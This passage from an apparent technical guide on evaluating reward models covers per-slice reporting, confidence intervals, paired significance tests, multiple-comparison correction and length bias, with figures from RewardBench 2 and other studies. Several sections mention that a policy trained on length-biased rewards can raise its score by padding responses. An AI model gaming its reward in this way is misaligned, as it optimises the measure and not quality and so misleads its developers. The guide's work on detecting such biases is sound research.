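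Natural errors are the better test of a reward model meant for training, because nobody instructs the policy to write falsehoods. But they are harder to collect in quantity, since testers have to wait for models to make mistakes and then find them. Malik and colleagues compromised with 213 natural and 269 planted cases, a total of 482, which is seven more than the final domain contains. A reward model that scored 90% on the planted errors and 75% on the natural ones would score about 83% overall, which overstates its accuracy on a policy's own mistakes. Reporting the two kinds as separate slices avoids this.

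The overall average can also steer developers towards training data that makes a reward model worse at judging facts. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, and on both together. These are the scores of the best models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
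| Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

Of the first two, the Skywork data gives the higher average but a Factuality score 13 points lower. On all five base models where they tried both datasets separately, the average was 1 to 4 points higher with the Skywork data, and Factuality was 9 to 13 points lower.

Even rewards designed for factuality can measure something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several methods of training models to be accurate, and uses each method's reward to score the responses from all of them. The rewards' rankings differed from each other and from those of the factuality benchmarks, and responses scored higher for length, format or brevity. The reward from one method, FLAME, ranked the original model's responses above those of the FLAME-trained model. A factual slice therefore needs pairs in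 which the accurate response isn't also the longer or better formatted one.

### Results from 2026

The top published scores on RewardBench 2 have changed little. In June 2026, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still ranked second in the *Skill-RM* (2026) comparison, with an average of 84.1. An experimental version trained on more data averages 86.5, a gain of 2.4 points, but its score on precise instructions rose by only 1.5 points, to 67.8.

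Other results from 2026 also show large changes hidden by an average. In *VERA* (2026), further training on judgments and user preferences raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's average on RewardBench 2 from 67.1% to 67.4%, but its Safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. If the average covers all six domains, the other five must have gained about 5 points on average. The drop in Safety is plausible because the training had no dedicated safety objective. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have recorded a small improvement.

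The two averages can even disagree about whether a change helped. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt before judging the responses. They left out Ties and tested on the prompts that remained after setting aside 100 from each domain:

| Domain | Test prompts | Without rubric | With rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
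| Factuality | 375 | 69.1% | 65.0% | −4.1 |
| Focus | 395 | 88.6% | 87.4% | −1.2 |
| Math | 83 | 70.7% | 73.5% | +2.8 |
| Precise instructions | 60 | 45.0% | 56.7% | +11.7 |
| Safety | 350 | 68.0% | 60.9% | −7.1 |
| **Slice-weighted average** | | 68.3% | 68.7% | +0.4 |
| **Item-weighted average** | | 73.8% | 71.0% | −2.8 |

Rubrics helped with instructions and hurt on safety and facts, but these effects largely cancel out in the published average, which is slice-weighted. The gain on precise instructions was seven prompts out of 60, and without it that average would have fallen by 1.9 points.

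Yue and colleagues then used the 100 prompts set aside from each domain to develop reusable judging instructions, which raised the same model's average to 86.8%. That average excludes Ties. Without Ties, the experimental Skywork model's average would be slightly higher, at 87.1%. Its 86.5% average includes Ties.

Training for one task can also harm another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on math, then code, then safety. Math training raised its RewardBench accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% on math and from 86.8% to 91.6% on code, but lowered it from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. Code training then raised code accuracy to 93.4% and lowered safety accuracy to 68.0%. Safety accuracy rose to 82.2% only after the judge was trained on safety, and by then math accuracy had fallen to 92.6%.

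The legal benchmark shows how unevenly a model can perform within one subject. Its five slices are knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing, and its overall score is item-weighted.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge (306) | Understanding (228) | Analysis (377) | Decision (296) | Writing (124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 81.4% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 82.7% |
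| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 93.0% | 78.7% | 88.1% | 73.0% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 70.6% | 84.1% | 79.7% | 72.6% |
| LegalOne-8B | 74.7% | 83.5% | 65.8% | 80.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 68.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 63.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy on knowledge and analysis, but on decisions it does worse than Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model that scores 74.5%. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, is barely better than chance on legal writing. Writing makes up only 9% of the comparisons, so this weakness hardly affects LegalOne-8B's overall score.

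The two Skywork models also swap places, with the Llama version ahead in every domain of RewardBench 2 but behind on every slice here. Reweighting RewardBench 2 could not have predicted this, because a weighted average covers only the slices in that test.

### Choosing the slices

Testers should choose the slices before they see any results. Otherwise they can mistake luck for a weakness or a strength. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 80% on every kind of task. If a tester divides 2,000 comparisons into 20 slices of 100, the lowest slice will typically score about 72% by chance, and a tester who noticed it afterwards could easily invent a reason for the low score.

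Choosing slices in advance doesn't rule out exploring others later. Stanford's AIMS Lab, for example, hosts item-level results from 188 models on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, so anyone can divide the prompts in a new way. But a weakness found this way is a hypothesis to check on new comparisons.

Each comparison should have several tags, because one prompt can be a coding task in Chinese with an objective answer. Liu and colleagues tagged the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2 by task category, how objective and how controversial the preference is, and which qualities the user wants. Tagging is easiest when the prompts come in. Tags must not depend on the reward model's scores, since a slice of "difficult" comparisons defined by one model's errors will make that model look bad.

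Slices based on different attributes overlap, so a tester should calculate a slice-weighted average over one attribute at a time. Otherwise, a comparison in both the "code" and "Chinese" slices will count twice.

Some failures appear only where two attributes meet. The Skywork reversal could come from the legal subject matter or from the Chinese language, and LegalRewardBench alone can't separate them. That would take four groups of comparisons, as in this invented example:

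| | General | Law | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% of 400 | 88% of 100 | 89.6% |
| Chinese | 86% of 100 | 60% of 25 | 80.8% |
| Both languages | 89.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% |

This model handles English law and general Chinese well, and fails only on Chinese law. The separate slices for law (82.4%) and Chinese (80.8%) make this one failure look like two mild weaknesses. Crossing all the attributes isn't practical, because the groups soon become too small. Six tasks, three languages and two levels of objectivity would make 36 groups, or about 52 prompts each on a test the size of RewardBench 2. Testers should cross two attributes only when they have a reason to suspect an interaction, and then collect extra comparisons for the smallest group.

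The report should give the worst slice next to the average, in the same sentence or row. The worst slice can be the one with the lowest accuracy, where the reward model is least reliable. Sometimes it is more useful to report the slice where the model is furthest behind the best model, because switching models would help most there. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores lowest on precise instructions, but its 66.3 is still the best among the top models in Malik and colleagues' results. It is furthest behind in math, where it trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 12 points.

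### The case for a single number

A developer who has to choose one of fifty versions of a reward model can rank them unambiguously by average accuracy, but not by a table of accuracies for each slice. The average also uses more comparisons than any slice, so chance affects it less.

An average fixed in advance also limits selective reporting, because only one model can rank first. In Malik and colleagues' table of top models, five different models lead at least one of the six domains, so five developers could each advertise a first place.

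The usual reply is that few users need the overall ranking. Nathan Lambert, who helped make RewardBench 2, told VentureBeat for its article *Your AI models are failing in production* that such benchmarks let people judge models by the qualities they need instead of by a "one-size-fits-all score". INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 illustrate what such a score leaves out.

To get a single ranking without ignoring the slices, developers can set a minimum accuracy for each slice that matters, discard any model that falls below one, and rank the rest by average accuracy weighted for expected use. A minimum of 80% on safety would have ruled out the retrained judge in *VERA*, whatever its average. Developers need to fix the minimums in advance, like the slices, and include enough comparisons in each slice that a good model is unlikely to fail by chance. The operators of a public leaderboard can't know each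 user's mix of tasks, so the slice-weighted average is a reasonable default there if the domain scores appear beside it.

### A table for the report

This template compares an old and a new version of a reward model. The numbers are invented.

| Slice | Comparisons | Share of expected use | Old version | New version | Change | Tie rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, natural errors | 300 | 40% | 74% | 70% | −4 | 2% |
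| Facts, planted errors | 300 | 0% | 88% | 94% | +6 | 1% |
| Math | 200 | 10% | 80% | 88% | +8 | 1% |
| Code | 200 | 10% | 78% | 86% | +8 | 3% |
| Precise instructions | 200 | 25% | 72% | 74% | +2 | 4% |
| Safety | 300 | 15% | 92% | 84% | −8 | 2% |
| **Item-weighted average** | 1,500 | | 81.5% | 82.7% | +1.2 | 2.1% |
| **Slice-weighted average** | | | 80.7% | 82.7% | +2.0 | 2.2% |
| **Use-weighted average** | | 100% | 77.2% | 76.5% | −0.7 | 2.5% |
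| **Worst slice** | | | 72% (instructions) | 70% (natural errors) | | |

A note under the table should give the chance level, the source of the labels in each slice, and the date the testers finalized the slices and weights. Each accuracy and each change also needs an uncertainty interval.

The new version is worse for the expected use, even though it scores higher on both standard averages. Planted errors have no weight in that use because the policy won't be told to make mistakes, and the gains in math and code apply to only a fifth of the prompts. A developer with this table would probably keep the old version and find out why safety fell by 8 points.

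## How uncertain a slice's accuracy is

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.3% on precise instructions, choosing the right response for 106 of 160 prompts. Another 160 prompts of the same kind would probably give it a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar items. The uncertainty is then how far the measured accuracy might be from the accuracy on the whole supply.

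### The interval for one slice

The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent comparisons, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 160 prompts, the standard error is 3.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 66.3% plus or minus 7.3 points. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

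The same formula gives the number of comparisons a slice needs. For a margin of *h* on either side, *n* must be at least 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*². At 80% accuracy, a margin of 5 points requires 246 comparisons. Halving the margin requires four times as many, or about 980.

This interval has a weakness, because it calculates the standard error from the measured accuracy, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, where each candidate has its own standard error. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

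$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here are the Wilson intervals for the Skywork model on RewardBench 2. The formula works for a choice among four responses as well as for pairs, since the model is either right or wrong on each prompt. The Ties domain is missing because its score isn't a simple share of correct answers.

| Domain | Prompts | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
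|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 96.8% to 99.2% |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 81.1% to 87.6% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 94.6% to 98.0% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6% | 71.0% to 83.0% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3% | 58.6% to 73.1% |

The two smallest domains have the widest intervals, which makes the slice-weighted average less certain than the item-weighted one. Over these five domains, the slice-weighted average is 84.7% ± 2.0 points, and the item-weighted average is 89.2% ± 1.4 points.

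### Slices of a hundred or fewer

The usual interval relies on a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The approximation fails when a slice is small, especially if the accuracy is close to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests.

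They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates on the results. These are the three intervals for a slice of 20 comparisons:

| Correct | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

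The usual interval extends above 100% accuracy when 19 of 20 answers are correct, and has zero width when all 20 are. The other two methods give nearly the same intervals as each other. Both take only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the usual interval, even for a large slice, where all three methods give almost the same result.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

All these formulas assume that the comparisons are independent. If a reward model misinterprets a prompt, it will probably get several comparisons with that prompt wrong, so six comparisons from one prompt carry less information than six from different prompts.

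Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Let *s_ic* be 1 if the model gets comparison *i* in cluster *c* right and 0 if not, and let *s̄* be the overall accuracy:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}$$

The added term covers every two comparisons in the same cluster. It grows when a model tends to get both right or both wrong, and is about zero when the results within a cluster are unrelated. By hand, it is easier to take each cluster's number of correct answers minus the number expected at the overall accuracy, square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by *n*. Here is an invented slice with 8 of 12 comparisons correct, so the expected number is 2 per prompt:

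| Prompt | Correct out of 3 | Difference from expected | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √6 / 12, or 20 points. The ordinary formula gives 14.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real models on three language-model tests. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones would. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

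Kohli's formula for counting independent judges also works for clusters of *m* comparisons each. A total of *n* comparisons is equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is now the correlation between results in the same cluster. For example, a test with 100 prompts and four ranked responses per prompt has six comparisons per prompt, or 600 in total. If the correlation within each prompt is 0.3, these are equivalent to 240 independent comparisons, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points.

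The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling, and also works for measures without a convenient formula:

1. Group the comparisons by prompt, using the same groups as for the training and test splits.
2. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original slice. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the accuracy on all the comparisons belonging to the drawn prompts, counting repeats.
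4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the range that holds the middle 95%.

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of resampling unit can matter. Four language models proposed research experiments for each of 200 groups of papers, and a judge compared the proposals in 1,200 pairs. Resampling whole groups of papers instead of single pairs made the intervals for the models' Bradley-Terry strengths 11% to 27% wider. Losing 38% of the comparisons would widen an interval by the same 27%. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples with either unit, because the gaps between them were large. These intervals are for the models' strength as proposal writers, not a reward model's accuracy, so the percentages don't transfer directly.

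Neither method is reliable with few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model that lets accuracy vary between clusters. The bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when measured accuracy is 100%, because every resample is also 100% correct. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of paper pairs in which an AI reviewer makes more comments on the weaker paper. One reviewer scored 100% on pairs chosen by human review scores, and its bootstrap interval ran from 100% to 100%.

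A judge that gives several verdicts on one comparison creates the same problem. Running it in both orders doesn't double the size of the test. Miller solves this by averaging the verdicts on each comparison, then calculating the standard error across comparisons. Averaging reduces what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, but not the noise from having a limited set of questions. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and that no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

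### Two models on the same comparisons

Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% on the 475 factuality prompts in RewardBench 2, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 74.1%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2} = \sqrt{1.74^2+2.01^2} = 2.66 \text{ points}$$

The difference is therefore 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 13.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were drawn. The comparison slightly favours Claude because Malik and colleagues tried two prompt formats for each judge and published the better result. By the same calculation, Skywork's lead of 4.4 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on precise instructions has a margin of error of 10.5 points, so we can't tell from these prompts which is better.

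Both models judged the same prompts, though, and some prompts are hard for every model. Comparing them item by item removes the variation in difficulty that they share. In Miller's formula, *r* is the correlation between the two models' results:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Take two invented reward models tested on the same 400 comparisons:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
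|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 40 | 330 |
| A wrong | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 310 | 90 | 400 |

Model A scores 82.5% and model B scores 77.5%. The correlation between their results on the same examples is 0.54, and accounting for it lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.8 points to 1.9. Without pairing, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points, so B might be the better model. With pairing, the interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points.

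McNemar's test uses the same table to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a lead. It ignores the 340 comparisons on which both models were right or both were wrong, because those favour neither. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to favour A or B. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen about 1.4% of the time.

With few disagreements, the test should use exact coin-toss probabilities instead of a normal approximation. *evalci*, a software library for these tests (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact version below 25 disagreements. The exact version can be decisive for close results. On the Society & Culture questions in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.51% and InternLM2-7B-Reward 74.95%, a difference of six comparisons out of 1,074. This difference would be significant at the 5%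 level under the exact test only if the models had disagreed on those six comparisons and no others, which is hardly plausible for two such different models.

Published accuracies often aren't enough for the test. The rubrics that Yue and colleagues gave their judge raised its score on precise instructions by seven prompts out of 60. If the rubrics corrected seven errors and caused none, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. If they corrected 12 and caused five, the figure is 14%. Publishing the result for every item would show how many errors the rubrics corrected and how many they caused.

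Pairing also reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the models disagree on 15% of comparisons, as in the invented table, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 460 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level. Two separate random samples would need about 1,000 each. On a slice of 160 comparisons, the true difference would have to be more than 8 points for even a paired test to have the same chance of detecting it.

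When comparisons share prompts, McNemar's test, like the ordinary standard error, wrongly treats them as independent. Testers can instead run a cluster bootstrap on the difference in accuracy, drawing the same prompts for both models each time. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how language models revise beliefs about characters in stories, uses a randomisation test. For each story, the test either swaps the human and model results on all the questions or leaves them unchanged, at random. It then recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats the whole process 99,999 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences at least as large as the observed one.

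### Thirty slices at once

A 95% interval misses the true accuracy one time in twenty. With 30 independent slices, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A developer who compares two equally good versions of a reward model on 30 slices will probably find at least one difference that looks real.

The most extreme result in a set is also partly luck, as with the lowest score among the 20 slices in the earlier example. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse when it inflates the top score on a leaderboard. Its analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, puts 13 models in the leading tier because their likely ranks overlap.

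Holm correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The procedure stops at the first failure. These are invented results for six slices:

| Slice | p-value | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.002 | 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083 | real change |
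| Code | 0.009 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | real change |
| Math | 0.020 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | not established, so stop |
| Precise instructions | 0.030 | | not established |
| Facts, natural errors | 0.040 | | not established |
| Facts, planted errors | 0.500 | | not established |

Without the correction, five slices would have passed.

A correction for multiple tests must count every comparison made, not just those reported. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, were significant without the correction but not with it. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't run a paired test, which compares models question by question and might have confirmed some of these gaps.

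Partial pooling addresses the same problem by adjusting the estimates. It moves each slice's accuracy towards the overall accuracy, and moves small slices the most. The Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues use for clusters offers a simple version, although they use it to estimate overall accuracy. If *θ* is the overall accuracy and *d* measures how similar the slices are, the pooled estimate is

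$$\frac{\text{number correct} + d\,\theta}{n+d}$$

A slice's adjusted accuracy is the accuracy it would have after adding *d* imaginary comparisons with average results. Suppose the overall accuracy is 85% and *d* is 40, which corresponds to slices whose true accuracies typically differ from the mean by 5 or 6 points. A slice with 12 correct out of 20 moves from 60% to 77%, while a slice with 120 correct out of 200 moves only from 60% to 64%.

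Both methods make a real failure in a small slice harder to see. If the true accuracy on those 20 comparisons is 60%, pooling hides two-thirds of the 25-point shortfall. Without correction, a one-sided test of whether the slice falls below 85% would detect the failure 75% of the time. With Holm correction across 30 slices and no other failures, the first threshold is 0.0017, and the chance of detection falls to 40%.

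Pooled estimates are therefore better for predicting accuracy across many ordinary slices, and corrected tests are better for public claims that one model beats another. When developers are looking for dangerous failures, a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, so they can screen with uncorrected results and then test each suspicious slice on, say, 100 new comparisons. If the true accuracy is 60%, the new interval will extend about 10 points either side of the new estimate and will almost certainly exclude 85%. Whatever the method, the report should print the raw count, such as 12 out of 20, beside any pooled estimate.

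### Labels, training runs and prompt sources

More comparisons shrink all of these intervals, but they don't correct wrong reference labels, which bias the accuracy itself.

The intervals also describe only one trained reward model. Retraining it with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data and other random choices, would give a slightly different accuracy. This variation matters for a claim that one training method beats another. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error rises only from 3.7 to 3.9 points on a slice of 160 pairs, but from 0.8 to 1.3 points on a large test.

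Testers can measure how much a result varies with the training seed by training several times. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' choices, repeated its paired bootstrap on the same 300 pairs for three training seeds. Its lead over GPT-4o on one measure stayed between 0.233 and 0.258. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares ways of training reward models, resamples both prompts and seeds, so one interval accounts for variation in both.

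The largest source of uncertainty that an interval leaves out is usually the choice of prompts. An interval covers new prompts from the same sources, but not a new subject or a different group of users. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses confidence intervals for the tasks in the test and separate, wider prediction intervals for future tasks. The Skywork model's item-weighted accuracy on the five domains was 89.2%, with a margin of 1.4 points. Its accuracy on Chinese legal comparisons was well outside that margin, at 70.9%, even though those offered only two responses instead of four.

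## Response length and context length

A reward model can reach high accuracy with a narrow interval by using a shortcut. The best-known shortcut is scoring longer responses higher. This works on much human preference data because people often prefer detailed answers, but a policy trained on the scores can then increase its reward by padding its responses. Length can also make judging harder, because a long response or document gives a reward model more text in which to miss something.

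Testers therefore need to measure three lengths, each with its own slices:

| Quantity | Example of a failure | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in length between the two responses | The model scores a padded, worse response higher | Chosen longer, rejected longer, about equal |
| Absolute length of the responses | The model misses a false claim halfway through a report | Bands of response length |
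| Length of the prompt and any documents in it (the context) | The model misses the passage that contradicts a response | Bands of context length |

These lengths can vary separately. Two 50-word summaries of a 300-page contract are short and equally long, but their context is enormous.

### Chosen longer and rejected longer

If the chosen response is longer in 700 of a test's 1,000 comparisons and the rejected response is longer in the other 300, a rule that always picks the longer response scores 70% regardless of content. It scores 100% on the 700 and 0% on the 300, so the unweighted average of the two accuracies is 50%, the same as guessing. A report should give the share of comparisons in which the chosen response is longer, because that share is the accuracy of the length rule.

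*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports this split for reward models trained on 30,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. It compares ordinary Bradley-Terry training with three ways of reducing length bias. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token (a word or word fragment). ODIN learns separate scores for length and quality. FiMi-RM, the paper's own method, fits a curve that predicts the score from length alone, then trains the reward model so that its scores don't correlate with the curve's predictions. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test comparisons.

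| Base model | Method | Overall | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Average of the two slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
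| | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

For each base model, the methods' overall accuracies differ by at most 1.4 points, but on comparisons where the rejected response is longer, they differ by up to 9 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. The ordinary Gemma model is less accurate than chance on those comparisons, and its overall accuracy is only 8 points above what the length rule would achieve.

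FiMi-RM has the lowest overall accuracy on Qwen but the highest average across the two slices. Its 7-point loss on the chosen-longer slice may not mean it judges content worse, because a model can score 100% there by always preferring the longer response. Zhao and colleagues also used the Qwen reward models to pick the best of eight responses. Judged by GPT-4 against a fixed set of reference responses, FiMi-RM's picks had a length-corrected win rate of 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary model's picks.

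The bias also depended on absolute length. In the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, the ordinary model's score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. An extra 40 tokens would therefore matter more when comparing two short responses than two long ones, and a single gap between the slices averages over both cases.

### Concise, verbose and wrong answers

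In human preference data, the longer response may differ from the shorter one in many other ways. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built comparisons that separate length from correctness in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they generated 100 solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked one correct and one wrong solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

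An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often in both versions. None of the five models did:

| Reward model | Concise correct above wrong | Verbose correct above wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
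| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths are similar. If the test had contained only verbose correct solutions, it would have ranked first by more than 12 points. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length.

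Some of the drop could come from mistakes rather than length, since a small model that stretches a solution to three times its length may add confusing or wrong steps, which a reward model should score lower. Another result suggests that length itself matters, at least for the last model in the table. Fein and colleagues averaged that model's internal states over verbose solutions and over concise ones, took the difference as a "verbosity" direction, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and accuracy on concise ones stayed about the same. The same correction recovered only 2 of the 7.5 points that the Skywork Llama model lost, so its drop is harder to explain.

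A simple correlation between score and length would not have shown the direction of the bias. On RewardBench 2, scores rose with length for all five models, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61, even though four of them penalised verbosity on the mathematics problems. Good responses to RewardBench 2 prompts may be longer, and some prompts may attract both longer responses and higher scores. Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out the second explanation. When Fein and colleagues did this with 64 responses per prompt on another set of prompts, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10.

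### Matching comparisons on length

A tester who can't construct new responses can select comparisons in which the two responses are close in length, for example within 10%. A length rule then has almost no length difference to use. However, this excludes most comparisons, and those that remain may be unusual. Matching on length also leaves other differences in place, such as formatting and which model wrote each response.

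Reweighting keeps the rest of the data. The tester groups comparisons by how many times longer the longer response is, then gives chosen-longer and rejected-longer comparisons equal weight within each group. Here is an invented test of 1,000 comparisons:

| Longer length divided by shorter | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 | 70% of 80 | 70% of 70 | 70% |
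| 1.1 to 2 | 80% of 400 | 62% of 200 | 71% |
| Over 2 | 92% of 200 | 40% of 50 | 66% |

The raw accuracy is 75.3%. Weighting the last column by the number of comparisons in each row (150, 600 and 250) gives 69.6%, close to the 70% in the length-matched row. The same weighting lowers the length rule's accuracy from 68% to exactly 50%.

Averaging the accuracies of the two whole slices, without grouping by length ratio, would give 71.3%. That figure is slightly too high, because large length differences lower this model's accuracy most when the rejected response is longer, and they are rarer in those comparisons.

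The reweighted accuracy is also less certain than the raw accuracy, because the 50 comparisons in the bottom row count as much as the 200 beside them. The 95% interval for accuracy on those 50 runs from 28% to 54%. A test with few long rejected responses needs more of them before reweighting is useful.

### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers are often better, though all these methods treat length as something to remove. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. A reward model that gives some credit for length may therefore be using real information about quality.

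The objection is sound as far as it goes, and a gap between the slices doesn't prove that a model judges badly. Suppose the longer response really is better in 70% of comparisons. A reward model has strong evidence from the content in half of them, where that evidence is right 90% of the time, and weak evidence in the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. The best policy is to follow the content when the evidence is strong and pick the longer response when it is weak:

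| Way of judging | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Longer is better in 70% | Longer is better in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Content, with length when unsure | 95% | 45% | 80% | 70% |

Using length raises accuracy by 5 points on this test and also produces a 50-point gap. This is a concern because a policy in training can make its responses longer without making them better, which weakens the link between length and quality. Once longer responses are better only half the time, the model that uses length is 5 points less accurate than the one that doesn't (last column).

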